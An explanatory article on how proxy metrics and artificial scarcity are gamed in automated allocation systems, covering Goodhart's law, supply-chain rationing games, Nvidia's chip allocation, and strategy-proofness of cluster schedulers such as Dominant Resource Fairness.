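# How Proxy Metrics and Artificial Scarcity Are Gamed in Automated Resource Allocation

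## Proxies, scarcity and the incentive to misreport

An automated allocation system uses a fixed procedure, usually run by software, to divide a scarce resource among people or organisations. Such systems allocate computing time, connections to the electricity grid, donor organs, cash aid and space in social media feeds. A fixed procedure is quick and cheap to run, and it treats like cases alike. But it is also predictable, so people who know which information affects the result have a reason to tamper with that information.

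Every such system has a goal, such as getting money to the poorest households, and a limited supply of what it hands out. The allocation rule is the procedure that turns information about the claimants into shares of the supply. This information consists of measurements and reports, which are claimants' statements about their needs, preferences or circumstances. A proxy metric is a measurable quantity used in place of the goal. For example, an aid agency that cannot observe a family's income may record what their roof is made of instead.

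Acting on the goal directly would be better but is rarely possible. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, give three reasons. Whoever runs the system cannot observe most goals, cannot foresee all the consequences of rewarding one thing over another, and has to choose between claimants. Choosing consistently means ranking the claimants on a single scale, which reduces a great deal of information to one number. Scarcity makes matters worse because it forces claimants to compete. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, argues that any proxy in a competitive system becomes a target for the competitors.

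### Goodhart's law

The usual name for this problem, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks could not control inflation directly, so they began trying to restrain it by managing the quantity of money. Each bank tended to pick the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the damage seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give this as the original formulation. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist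 Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities.

The popular wording of Goodhart's law is broader and blunter than the original, which said only that observed correlations tend to collapse once policymakers rely on them. Goodhart did not offer a theory. In an encyclopedia entry that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation.

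So how often does it hold? Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat this as a mathematical question. They write the proxy M as the goal G plus a discrepancy D, so that M = G + D, then select only cases in which M exceeds some threshold m, and raise m. If G and D both follow bell curves, and G varies more than D, the average value of the goal among the selected cases approaches m multiplied by

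(a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the discrepancy and c their covariance. Suppose the goal varies four times as much as the discrepancy and the two are unrelated. The fraction is then 4/5. Picking ever higher scorers keeps delivering more of what the selector wanted, about 80% of what the scores suggest, even though the correlation between score and goal inside the selected group fades towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form. In the weak form the goal stalls below its maximum. In the strong form it falls to its minimum, and their example needs two ingredients: very large discrepancies that are not especially rare, and a tendency for large discrepancies to go with low values of the goal. In one version of the example, doubling the threshold cuts the average goal to a quarter. There are also cases with no Goodhart effect at all,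 where the proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum.

Majka and El-Mhamdi, however, leave out adversaries, who are the main concern in allocation. Gaming means raising one's share by changing the information the rule uses without serving the rule's purpose. Gaming seems likely to create both conditions for the strong form, since faked values can be very large and the claimants with the weakest real case often have the most to gain from faking.

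Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a metric can fail as a target. In regressional failure, selecting on a noisy measure also selects for luck. In extremal failure, a relationship may not hold outside the range in which people observed it. In causal failure, the regulator's own intervention may break the link between the measure and the goal. In adversarial failure, someone with different aims may break that link. They tie the adversarial kind to Campbell's law, a related principle from social science. Under Campbell's law, the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator and distort whatever it was meant to track. Disappointing results after a metric becomes a target are not by themselves evidence of gaming, because the regressional effect produces them even when everyone is honest.

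### Improving, changing the measurement, lying

A claimant who wants a larger share can improve what the allocator actually cares about, change only the measurement of it, or lie. The last two are gaming. Misreporting is gaming by making false statements about needs, preferences or facts.

John and colleagues retell an example from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared plague paid a bounty for dead rats and later, when the corpses piled up, for tails alone. Some residents then cut off rats' tails and let the animals go, which defeated the purpose, and others went further and bred rats for their tails. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their stock and the rat population surged. None of this required lying, since the tails were real. If the officials had instead paid on a catcher's word, people could have collected the bounty by reporting a false count, without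 any rats at all. Penalties for lying would have deterred false counts but not breeding, which is why misreporting should be distinguished from gaming a proxy.

John and colleagues argue that whether people improve or game a proxy depends on the size of the stakes and on whether they can raise the proxy without advancing the goal, which in practice often seems to be easier. They also stress that the failure is often partial. School grades, for example, can inflate for years while still distinguishing stronger students from weaker ones.

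*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models how applicants choose between manipulation and real improvement when a firm accepts everyone whose score clears a threshold. Each applicant weighs the difficulty of an action against how much it raises the chance of acceptance. The model assumes that manipulation is easier but improvement raises the score more. Applicants just below the threshold therefore favour manipulation, because a small increase will probably be enough. A firm that foresees this sets a higher threshold, which more applicants can reach only through real improvement. The conclusion depends on these assumptions, and an allocator with a fixed supply has less freedom than a lender to set the threshold, because the number of claimants largely determines it.

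Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask which measurements to combine. Their running example is a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework answers. Suppose an hour of study adds three marks to the test and three to the homework, while an hour of cheating adds five to the test alone and an hour of copying adds five to the homework alone. If only the test counts, an hour of cheating earns five marks and an hour of study three. If both count equally, study earns six and cheating or copying five. But if study adds only two marks to each, an hour split evenly between cheating and copying adds two and a half to each, and no weighting that rewards higher marks can make study the better choice. In general, an evaluator can induce the intended effort only if participants cannot get better measurements by shifting that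 effort into other activities. If any sensible scoring rule can induce it, a simple weighted sum can too.

Kleinberg and Raghavan are sceptical of keeping the rule secret instead, because outsiders can infer much of it from its decisions and insiders who already know it gain an unfair advantage. Repeated testing may discourage gaming more than secrecy does. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) models agents who face an endless series of tests. In its simulations, never gaming did best among the randomly mixed strategies, though the outcome depends on how the designer arranges the tests. Economists have also tried to build the expected manipulation into the formula, as in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020).

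### Physical and artificial scarcity

Some shortages are physical. A computing cluster, for example, has a fixed number of processors until more are delivered. Artificial scarcity is a shortage that rules or participants' behaviour create, or make worse than the physical limit of supply would. Most real shortages are partly physical and partly artificial, and it is often hard to tell how much of each.

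Caps and quotas are the most obvious source of artificial scarcity. An import quota makes a good scarce in one country while supplies sit in warehouses abroad. Artificial scarcity can still be justified, as when a fishing quota creates a shortage today to prevent a worse one later.

Another source of artificial scarcity is claims that people can hold for free. If diners can book tables at three restaurants and cancel two at the last minute, all three may turn people away and then end up half empty. The restaurants have as many tables as before, but the number of bookings no longer matches the number of people who want to eat.

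Participants can also withhold supply. In the early 1930s Brazil's National Coffee Council burned coffee to force up the price. Withholding works only if a participant, alone or with allies, controls enough of the market to affect the price.

Hoarding overlaps with these but has a different motive. It means holding more of a resource, or more claims to it, than one expects to use, for fear of not getting it later. A prudent reserve can look the same to an operator, since both leave machines idle on an ordinary day. For example, a research team that normally uses 60 machines but needs 75 on one day in twenty can justify a reserve of 15 from its own record of use. If it keeps 120 because of a rumour that the operator will refuse requests next month, it is hoarding the last 45, a number based on what it expects other people to do. Hoarding also worsens the shortage for other teams, which gives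 them more reason to hoard.

### Two users and one hundred units

A small example shows how these pressures undermine a rule that looks fair. An operator has 100 units to share between two users, A and B, each of whom needs 80. The operator applies the proportional rule, which divides the supply in proportion to the amounts requested:

A's share = 100 × (A's request) / (A's request + B's request).

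| A requests | B requests | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| 160 | 80 | 67 | 33 |
| 160 | 160 | 50 | 50 |

Honest requests give each user 50 units. If A doubles its request, A gains 17 units and B loses 17. If B then doubles its request too, both are back at 50, but the operator now has requests for 320 units against a real need of 160.

A has no reason to stop at 160. If B is honest, A could get the full 80 by requesting 320. B could then get 80 by requesting 1,280. The requests keep growing unless the system caps them, in which case both users end up requesting the maximum.

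The inflation doesn't change anyone's final share when users are identical, but it misallocates resources when their needs differ. If A still needs 80 units and B needs 30, honest requests would give them about 73 and 27. If both request the maximum to be safe, each gets 50, leaving B with 20 unused units and A 30 short. The operator could tell the two users apart only by their requests, which are now identical.

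A rule is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever their needs and whatever the others request. A single counterexample shows that a rule is not strategy-proof, and the second row of the table is one for the proportional rule. An operator can easily achieve strategy-proofness alone by giving each user 50 units regardless of what they request, but this wastes 20 units whenever B needs only 30. In this example, the uniform rule, which gives everyone the same cap and passes unused shares on to the rest, avoids both the waste and the incentive to misreport. Strategy-proofness protects only against false reports, so it would not have helped in Hanoi, where the payment depended on a count of tails.

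Four questions therefore matter in judging any system of this kind. One is what the system measures and what it accepts as reported, because that determines how a claimant can game it.

The incentive to misreport also depends on what a false signal costs. In the example, requesting more units is free. If the operator charged for every unit requested, granted or not, A would no longer gain by raising its request from 80 to 160 once the charge per unit exceeded about a fifth of what a granted unit is worth to A. However, honest users would pay the charge too.

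When only A inflates, the 17 units come from B. The operator may not notice, because all 100 of its units are in use.

Gaming is hard to prove. A model can show that participants would benefit from gaming, but not that any of them do it. A suspicious pattern in the data may have an innocent explanation; for example, what looks like hoarding may be a legitimate reserve. Audits, internal messages and court records are better evidence of intent, but they usually cover only the few participants whom someone had already decided to investigate.

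## Supply chains: inflated orders during shortages

A manufacturer that runs short has to ration its product, and often it knows what customers need only from their orders. A shop that expects rationing has the same reason to ask for more than it needs as the two users who shared 100 units. Unlike those users, a shop normally has to pay for whatever arrives, so a large order carries some risk.

### The rationing game

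*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) models this situation as a "rationing game". A manufacturer sells one product to several identical retailers, who place their orders before anyone knows how much it will produce. If output covers all the orders, each retailer receives what it ordered. Otherwise the manufacturer applies the proportional rule.

Each retailer loses an amount p on every sale it misses and an amount h on every unit left unsold. If supply were certain, its best order would be the quantity z at which

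probability that demand is no more than z = p / (p + h).

For example, if a missed sale costs four times as much as an unsold unit, the retailer should order enough to cover demand 80% of the time. If rationing is possible, the retailer has a reason to order more than z. A larger order brings a larger share if output falls short, and it hurts the retailer only if output is ample, because the retailer then receives everything it ordered. Lee and colleagues prove that when a shortage is possible, every retailer orders more than z in equilibrium, where no retailer could do better by changing only its own order.

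Fear of being stuck with surplus goods discourages retailers from inflating orders, and generous terms of sale remove that fear. A buyer who can cancel for free can order double, wait, and cancel the surplus when supply returns. Lee and colleagues count free returns and easy cancellation among the causes of gaming, and describe a contract that some computer and retail companies use to limit both. The buyer gives a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30% four weeks later and by up to 15% four weeks after that, and must then buy the final amount. A buyer who needs 50 units and forecasts 100 would have to buy about 60, even after the largest allowed cuts. Deposits discourage inflated orders in a similar way.

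Because buyers inflate their orders only when they expect a shortage, orders rise faster than sales in busy periods and fall further afterwards. This is one cause of the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more than sales and the swings grow at each step up the supply chain. Wholesalers inflate their orders if they expect the manufacturer to ration, and retailers do the same if they expect wholesalers to run short.

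The bullwhip effect alone is not evidence of gaming. Procter & Gamble found that distributors' orders for nappies varied more than consumer demand could explain, but Lee and colleagues identify three other causes that don't involve rationing: retailers treat a jump in sales as a sign of more to come, order in batches, and stock up when prices are low.

Inflated orders can also mislead the supplier about how much capacity to build. *Supplier Capacity Decisions Under Retailer Competition and Delays* reports an experiment in which people playing the supplier responded to inflated orders by building too much capacity, and also ended up with backlogs and high costs.

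### The proportional and uniform rules compared

Suppose a supplier has 100 units for three retailers that need 80, 40 and 30. The table shows what each retailer receives under the two rules, and what each receives under the proportional rule if the smallest retailer orders 51 units instead of 30.

| Retailer's need | Proportional rule, honest orders | Proportional rule, smallest orders 51 | Uniform rule, honest orders |
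|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 53 | 47 | 35 |
| 40 | 27 | 23 | 35 |
| 30 | 20 | 30 | 30 |

Under the proportional rule, the smallest retailer can fill its whole need by exaggerating its order, which leaves less for the other two. The uniform rule starts from an equal split of about 33 units each. The smallest retailer needs only 30, so the other two share the remainder and get 35 each. Neither of them can get more by ordering more, because both are already at the cap, and the smallest already has all it can sell.

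*An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity* (Lariviere and Cachon, 1999) shows that the uniform rule always has exactly one equilibrium, in which all retailers order the amount they want. Under the proportional rule there may be no equilibrium, and a retailer can then justify any order above the amount it wants.

The uniform rule encourages honest orders, but it leaves retailers with large, genuine needs short. In the example, the biggest retailer gets 44% of what it could sell, while the smallest gets all it could sell. Suppose each retailer earns $1 on its first unit and steadily less on each further one, down to nothing on the last unit it needs. With honest orders, the three together earn about $67 under the proportional rule and $62 under the uniform rule. But if all three inflate their orders to the same maximum under the proportional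 rule, as in the two-user example, each gets 33 units, the smallest cannot sell three of them, and the total drops to about $61.

Cachon and Lariviere (1999) prove in *Capacity Choice and Allocation* that no allocation rule both induces truthful orders and maximises the retailers' total profit. Switching to a truthful rule can leave the supplier and the retailers worse off. The supplier may build more capacity under a rule that retailers can manipulate, though inflated orders will still make that capacity look too small.

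The uniform rule works when each retailer has its own local market, but Cho and Tang (2014) explain in *Technical Note-Capacity Allocation Under Retail Competition* that it can fail when retailers sell to the same customers. In the example, if the smallest retailer ordered 200 units, it would receive 33 and leave each of the others with nearly two fewer. A retailer with its own market has no use for the extra three units, but one with competitors might waste them to keep its rivals short. The uniform rule also rewards false identities. If the largest retailer posed as two retailers that need 40 units each, each of the four claimants would receive 25, and it would collect 50 instead of 35. Under the proportional rule, a retailer gains nothing by splitting its order.

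### Turn-and-earn: allocation by past sales

Lee and colleagues suggested dividing supply during a shortage according to past sales rather than orders, as General Motors, Texas Instruments and Hewlett-Packard already did. In the car industry the practice is called turn-and-earn, because a dealer who sells ("turns") a car earns the right to another. A sale is harder to fake than an order, since somebody has to buy the car. But past sales are still a proxy for what customers in each area will want next, and dealers can push them up.

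*Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales* (Cachon and Lariviere, 1999) models two dealers who are too far apart to compete for customers. A slow period comes first, and a busy one may follow. In the busy period, the manufacturer takes the difference between the two dealers' earlier sales, reserves that many cars for the dealer who sold more, and divides the rest equally. If there are 100 cars and the dealers sold 40 and 30 in the slow period, the leader gets 10 reserved cars and half of the other 90, for a total of 55, and the other dealer gets 45. Each extra sale in the slow period therefore gets a dealer an extra half a car in the busy one.

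The first few extra sales barely reduce a dealer's profit, because profit changes little near its peak. Both dealers therefore sell more than they otherwise would, at lower prices. Since both do it, each still gets 50 cars, as under an equal split. The dealers have given up profit to defend their allocations, while the manufacturer gains because less of its factory stands idle. In general, the supply chain as a whole probably benefits when capacity is moderately tight and loses when it is very tight.

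This model depends on a fixed wholesale price. A manufacturer that raised its price whenever demand rose would not need to ration, but car makers often keep prices steady even for their most popular models.

Turn-and-earn may also lock in an early lead, since a dealer with few cars cannot sell enough to earn more. Cachon and Lariviere give the example of Dave Smith Motors, a dealer in Kellogg, Idaho, a town of 3,000 people. It sold 4,000 Dodge trucks a year by pricing aggressively, advertising widely and drawing buyers from far away. A Dodge dealer in Boise, the state capital, received about 720 vehicles a year. The example shows how far a dealer's sales can depart from the size of its local market, but it doesn't prove gaming, since the sales were real and may have suited Dodge well.

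### Runs on stock in a supermarket chain

Researchers took two decades to produce field evidence for the rationing game. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) checked the examples earlier writers had cited and found little evidence behind them. Hewlett-Packard's managers could not tell real orders from phantom ones. Cisco's chief strategy officer said the company knew about multiple orders but not how many there were. A researcher who looked for gaming in a Spanish supermarket concluded that it was unlikely to be significant there.

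Bray and colleagues then studied 73 large stores of a Chinese supermarket chain, all supplied by one warehouse in Shanghai. Their data cover April 2011 to December 2014 and contain 3.6 million daily observations of everyday goods such as shampoo, cooking oil and toilet paper. Each morning the ordering software suggested a quantity for every product. The employees in charge of each category could see the warehouse's stock on the same screen, and they changed about a tenth of the suggestions.

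When the warehouse's stock of a product was in its lowest tenth, the warehouse filled only 36% of orders, compared with 95% the rest of the time. In those periods, the chance that a store ordered the product on a given day rose from 9.6% to 12.8%, an increase of about a third. Of the 61 stores with enough data to compare, 60 showed this pattern.

Bray and colleagues controlled for sales and prices, including those of the following week, because a surge in demand could also explain the effect by emptying the warehouse and prompting new orders at the same time. The effect remained in all 16 versions of the analysis and was stronger for products that the warehouse rationed more. The software's formula did not use the warehouse's stock level, which also suggests that employees caused the effect. Two store managers confirmed in interviews that their staff ordered early when the warehouse ran low,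 and said that failing to watch its stock would be negligent.

This is good evidence of hoarding, but not of misreporting. The warehouse filled orders first come, first served, and nearly always in full or not at all, so a store gained nothing by exaggerating its needs. The stores wanted the goods they ordered, but they wanted them sooner than they would have if the warehouse had been full. Bray and colleagues liken this to a bank run, in which depositors each act sensibly but together cause the failure they feared.

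To estimate how much the runs added to the bullwhip effect, they simulated the same chain with the warehouse's stock hidden from the stores. The runs had raised their measures of the effect by 6% to 19%. Most of the bullwhip effect came from ordering in batches. The simulation suggests hiding the stock level as a simple remedy, which seems to contradict Lee and colleagues' advice that manufacturers share information about supply. Both could be right, since buyers have no reason to hoard when they can see that the warehouse is full, but do when they can see it emptying.

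### Laboratory games

In an experiment, researchers assign each participant's need, so they can observe misreporting directly, which is rarely possible in the field. Spiliotopoulou, Donohue and Gürbüz (2022), in *Ordering Behavior and the Impact of Allocation Mechanisms*, tested the proportional rule, the uniform rule and a "linear" rule that cuts every order by the same number of units. Participants played retailers supplied by a central warehouse. Stock was too low in some rounds and too high in others, and the surplus gave retailers a reason to order less than they needed.

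According to Gürbüz, participants ordered their true need 45% of the time under the uniform rule, where theory predicts they always would, and less than 10% of the time under the other two. Retailers who misreported their needs reduced their own profits, even under the rules that seem to encourage misreporting. Spiliotopoulou and colleagues also tested a "tailored" uniform rule, which allows different retailers different amounts without rewarding exaggeration. It led to about as much honest ordering as the uniform rule and allocated stock more efficiently when the retailers' needs differed.

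People also inflate their orders less than theory predicts. *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Capacity Allocation Games with the Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Chen, Su and Zhao, 2012) paid participants to play a two-retailer game under the proportional rule. The equilibrium prediction "substantially exaggerates" how much they over-ordered. Players moved closer to it with practice but might never have reached it. In a later experiment with uncertain demand, *Decision Bias in Capacity Allocation Games with Uncertain Demand* (Chen and Zhao, 2015) found that theory also overstated how readily retailers would tell the truth. Real buyers seem to inflate their orders somewhat in most conditions, but rarely to the extreme. *Cognitive Hierarchy in Capacity Allocation Games* suggests one explanation, that retailers differ in how well they anticipate each other's strategies. Its model predicts larger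 orders when capacity shrinks or when fewer retailers share it.

### AI chips

Nvidia's AI chips were probably the most valuable rationed goods in 2026. *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia indicated in late August that supply could fall about $100 billion short of what customers needed in 2027. By late November, The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* described growing questions about a possible glut in 2027. Inflated orders could explain the talk of both a shortage and a glut, but so could uncertainty about how much computing power AI companies would need.

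Nvidia has not published a rule for allocating its chips among cloud companies, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, watches the allocation closely. He also has to keep those companies loyal to Nvidia rather than to AMD or Google's chips, according to Le Fil IA's *Nvidia garde la main sur l'attribution de ses puces aux clouds d'IA* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article by The Information. If so, a cloud company's share depends on Nvidia's commercial interests as well as the company's needs.

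Nvidia now requires "neoclouds", companies that buy its chips and rent out the computing power, to list their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates chips. It can also take chips back if the data centre meant for them falls behind schedule. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, attributes both points to The Information. Nvidia declined to comment.

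Customer lists would make phantom orders harder, since Nvidia could notice if three neoclouds claimed the same customer. Reclaiming chips from late projects discourages companies from holding chips they cannot yet use. Neither measure is evidence that neoclouds had been inflating their orders. Faisal attributes the checks to export controls, which the United States had tightened less than two weeks earlier to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad.

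Other checks have the same purpose. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports a 51% non-Chinese quota for Nvidia's partners. *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) describes inspectors visiting sites and staff calling customers to check whether their business was genuine. A smuggler who invents a customer to get chips is misreporting where the chips will go, which differs from a retailer inflating an order.

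Nvidia is itself a buyer in supply chains with shortages, and it has reserved capacity at nearly every stage of production. Uko (2026) reports in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* that it is committing billions of dollars to expand its suppliers' output through 2028. Martin argues that this spending adds to the industry's shortages. Still, a company that pays for new factories commits its own money, unlike a buyer who places orders it can cancel for free.

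Further down the chain, some AI startups appear to have rented more servers than they need and are now renting out the excess, according to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*. Most likely, they overestimated how many they would need. They may instead have hoarded servers because they feared finding none later, but the brokers' accounts do not establish this. Evidence of gaming would be duplicate orders placed with several suppliers and then cancelled, or internal plans showing that a company requested more than it expected to use.

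Renting out surplus servers puts them to use, which eases the shortage. It also makes over-committing cheaper, much as free returns to suppliers make over-ordering cheaper for a shop. A startup that knows it can rent out its surplus has less reason to be careful about how much it reserves next time.

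## Shared computing clusters: overstated demand and busy work

Researchers and engineers who share a computing cluster, a group of linked machines, often pay nothing for what they request, so they have less reason to limit their requests than a shop that can be stuck with surplus stock. A cluster also has to divide several resources at once, because most jobs need both processors (CPUs) and memory, and many also need graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models.

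### What a scheduler does

A program called a scheduler allocates the cluster's capacity. A user submits a job, which may consist of many tasks, and states what each task needs, for example 2 CPUs and 2 GB of memory. On many clusters the user also estimates how long the job will run. The scheduler queues the job, decides when to run it, finds machines with enough free capacity and reserves that capacity until the job finishes or reaches its time limit. It often reserves whole GPUs, so if a job uses a twentieth of a GPU, the rest sits idle.

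Before a job starts, the scheduler usually has only the user's request to rely on. Once the job is running, the scheduler can measure what the job consumes. Users can therefore game a cluster with false requests or fake activity.

Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, then at the University of California, Berkeley, described two real incidents in *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a 2011 talk. In one, a cloud provider set separate quotas for the slots that ran map tasks, which process separate pieces of a large data set, and the slots that ran reduce tasks, which combine the results. Some users found that the map quota was low, so they wrote programs that did the map work inside reduce slots.

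In the other incident, a search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example 80% of the time. Users met the target by running busy-loops, code that repeats endlessly without producing anything.

Ghodsi and colleagues named neither company, gave no figures, and were promoting their own scheduler. Stoica and Ghodsi's lecture *Multi-tenancy in Datacenters* (2018) repeated both stories without adding much. Still, the stories describe what users did and why, which utilisation figures alone cannot show, since the busy-loops would have raised utilisation and looked like a success.

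Neither trick required a false statement. Like the rat tails in Hanoi, the map work was real, though it ran in the wrong slots, and the loops did occupy the processors.

Users can also game a scheduler designed to maximise utilisation by overstating what their tasks need. Ghodsi and colleagues gave the example of a cluster with 100 CPUs and 100 GB of memory, and two users whose tasks each need 1 CPU and 2 GB. Memory runs out after 50 tasks, when half the CPUs are still idle. If one user claims to need 2 CPUs per task, that user's tasks appear to use all the CPUs and memory, so the scheduler favours them even though the extra CPUs do nothing.

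### Dominant Resource Fairness

With a single resource, the uniform rule (max-min fairness) leaves users nothing to gain by exaggerating their demand. With several resources, it isn't obvious what to equalise. Giving everyone the same number of tasks rewards people with big tasks. *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance Through Proportional Fairness* (2014) points out that this rule makes each user's share proportional to their stated requirements, so it is not strategy-proof.

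A scheduler that adds up each user's percentages of all the resources and equalises the totals has a different flaw. Suppose two users share a cluster with 70 CPUs and 70 GB of memory. Each of the first user's tasks needs 2 CPUs and 2 GB, and each of the second's needs 1 CPU and 2 GB. Equal totals give the first user 43% of the CPUs and 43% of the memory, so that user would do better with a separate cluster half the size.

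Ghodsi and colleagues proposed Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF), which applies max-min fairness to users' dominant shares. A user's dominant resource is the one of which the user takes the largest fraction, and that fraction is the user's dominant share.

In the paper's main example, a cluster has 9 CPUs and 18 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, or 1/9 of the CPUs and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of user B's tasks needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB, or 1/3 of the CPUs and 1/18 of the memory, so B's dominant resource is CPUs. The scheduler repeatedly launches a task for the user with the smaller dominant share. Both start with nothing, and B, whose tasks are larger, goes first.

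| Next task goes to | A's dominant share | B's dominant share | CPUs left | Memory left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 3/9 | 6 | 17 GB |
| A | 2/9 | 3/9 | 5 | 13 GB |
| A | 4/9 | 3/9 | 4 | 9 GB |
| B | 4/9 | 6/9 | 1 | 8 GB |
| A | 6/9 | 6/9 | 0 | 4 GB |

The CPUs have now run out. A runs three tasks on two-thirds of the memory, and B runs two tasks on two-thirds of the CPUs. Algebra gives the same answer. If A runs x tasks and B runs y, equal dominant shares mean 2x/9 = y/3, and using all nine CPUs means x + 3y = 9, so x = 3 and y = 2.

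Now suppose B lies about what its tasks need. The next table assumes that the scheduler can hand out fractions of a task.

| B's request per task | B receives | Tasks B can really run | Tasks A can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 CPUs, 1 GB (true) | 6 CPUs, 2 GB | 2 | 3 |
| 4 CPUs, 1 GB | 6 CPUs, 1.5 GB | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 CPUs, 2 GB | 6 CPUs, 4 GB | 2 | 3 |
| 3 CPUs, 9 GB | 3 CPUs, 9 GB | 1 | 2.25 |

B cannot gain by misreporting its demands. To run more than two tasks, B would need more than 6 of the cluster's 9 CPUs, a dominant share above two-thirds. The rule keeps dominant shares equal, so A's would also have to exceed two-thirds, and A would then be using more than 3 CPUs. Together they would need more CPUs than the cluster has.

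An economist might prefer a market such as competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, in which each user starts with an equal part of every resource and trades at market prices. In the same example, A ends up with 91% of the memory and B with 55% of the CPUs, enough for about 4.1 and 1.6 tasks. The market uses the whole cluster, while DRF leaves 4 GB idle, but it also lets B gain by lying. If B claims to need 2 GB per task instead of 1, B's share of the CPUs rises to 60%, enough for 1.8 tasks, and A drops to 3.6 tasks.

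B's invented need for memory raises the price of memory. Because the users' budgets are fixed, CPUs become cheaper, by about a sixth in this case, and B benefits because it spends most of its budget on CPUs. But too large a lie would hurt B. If it claimed 9 GB per task, it could run only one task. *Multi-resource fairness* (2014) also notes that under proportional fairness, which leads to the same division here, a user who knows what the others need can gain by carefully overstating its need for a resource other than its dominant one.

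According to Stoica and Ghodsi, by 2018 DRF was the standard scheduling rule in Hadoop and Mesos, two widely used systems for running clusters, and Twitter used it on around 10,000 machines. Other researchers had proved that, under certain assumptions, DRF is the only rule that is strategy-proof, wastes nothing that someone could use, and leaves every user at least as well off as an equal share of the cluster would. But when companies divided a cluster among departments and then among teams within them, Hadoop's versions of DRF could leave resources unused or starve some users.

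Real tasks are also indivisible, since half a task is usually worthless. *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (Metin, 2025) shows that this breaks the guarantee. Suppose a cluster can run four identical tasks and two users each want to run as many as possible. If both make honest requests, each runs two. If one user presents three tasks as a single large one, the scheduler grants that request and has room for only one of the other user's tasks.

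Users can gain more from this loophole when larger requests are allowed. Because the scheduler always serves whoever is behind, a user who bundles tasks can finish ahead of a user with plenty of work by at most one bundle. On a cluster that can run 400 tasks, a user would gain almost nothing by bundling tasks in threes but a great deal by requesting 300 at once. Metin considers capping the size of requests but notes that a cap would shut out genuinely large tasks. *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, by Parkes, Procaccia and Shah, develops a separate mechanism for indivisible tasks.

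### When demand changes over time

The discussion so far has assumed that each user's demand is constant. But most people's needs come in bursts, and a rule that is fair at every moment can be very unfair over a month.

Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, give an example with three users who each contribute 1 unit of computing per round to a shared pool. Over three rounds, two of them want 2 units every round, while the third wants nothing until the last round and then wants 6. Max-min fairness, applied separately to each round, gives the two steady users 1.5, 1.5 and 1 units, for a total of 4 each. The third user gets only 1 unit in total, despite having lent out 2 and wanting as much overall as the others.

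One fix is to track how much each user has received and favour whoever has received least, but users can then gain by asking for less than they need. Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos (2022), in *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands*, explain this with an example from earlier work. Each round has 8 units to share, and the rule makes the users' running totals as equal as possible.

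| Round | Users who want 8 units each | User 1 receives if honest | User 1 receives after claiming to need nothing in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | | 9 | 10 |

User 1 sits out round 1, so it enters round 2 with nothing, level with user 3, and takes half the supply instead of a quarter. In round 3 it is still well behind user 2, who took everything in round 1, so the rule lets it catch up. As a result, user 3 ends up with 4 units instead of 6.

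Fikioris and colleagues prove that, with one resource, no lie can raise a user's total by more than 50%, and they construct cases in which the gain approaches 41%. Exaggerating demand never helps a user in this setting. With several resources, the possible gain can be larger, depending on how much users' needs differ, and exaggerating can help if some users need only some of the resources.

They doubt that many people would try it. User 1 has to know what everyone will want in later rounds, and if its own need disappears after round 1, it has given up 4 units without gaining anything. This seems right for a cluster with hundreds of unpredictable users, but it is less reassuring where two or three teams share a cluster and know each other's deadlines.

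Karma, which Midhul Vuppalapati and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds explicit credits. As Zahedi and Freeman describe it, Karma guarantees each user a fixed fraction of that user's own contribution in every round and gives the rest to the users who have received least so far. Users earn credits when others borrow what they donated and lose credits when they borrow. Karma is not strategy-proof either. If the guaranteed fraction is zero, Karma becomes the running-total rule from the example above.

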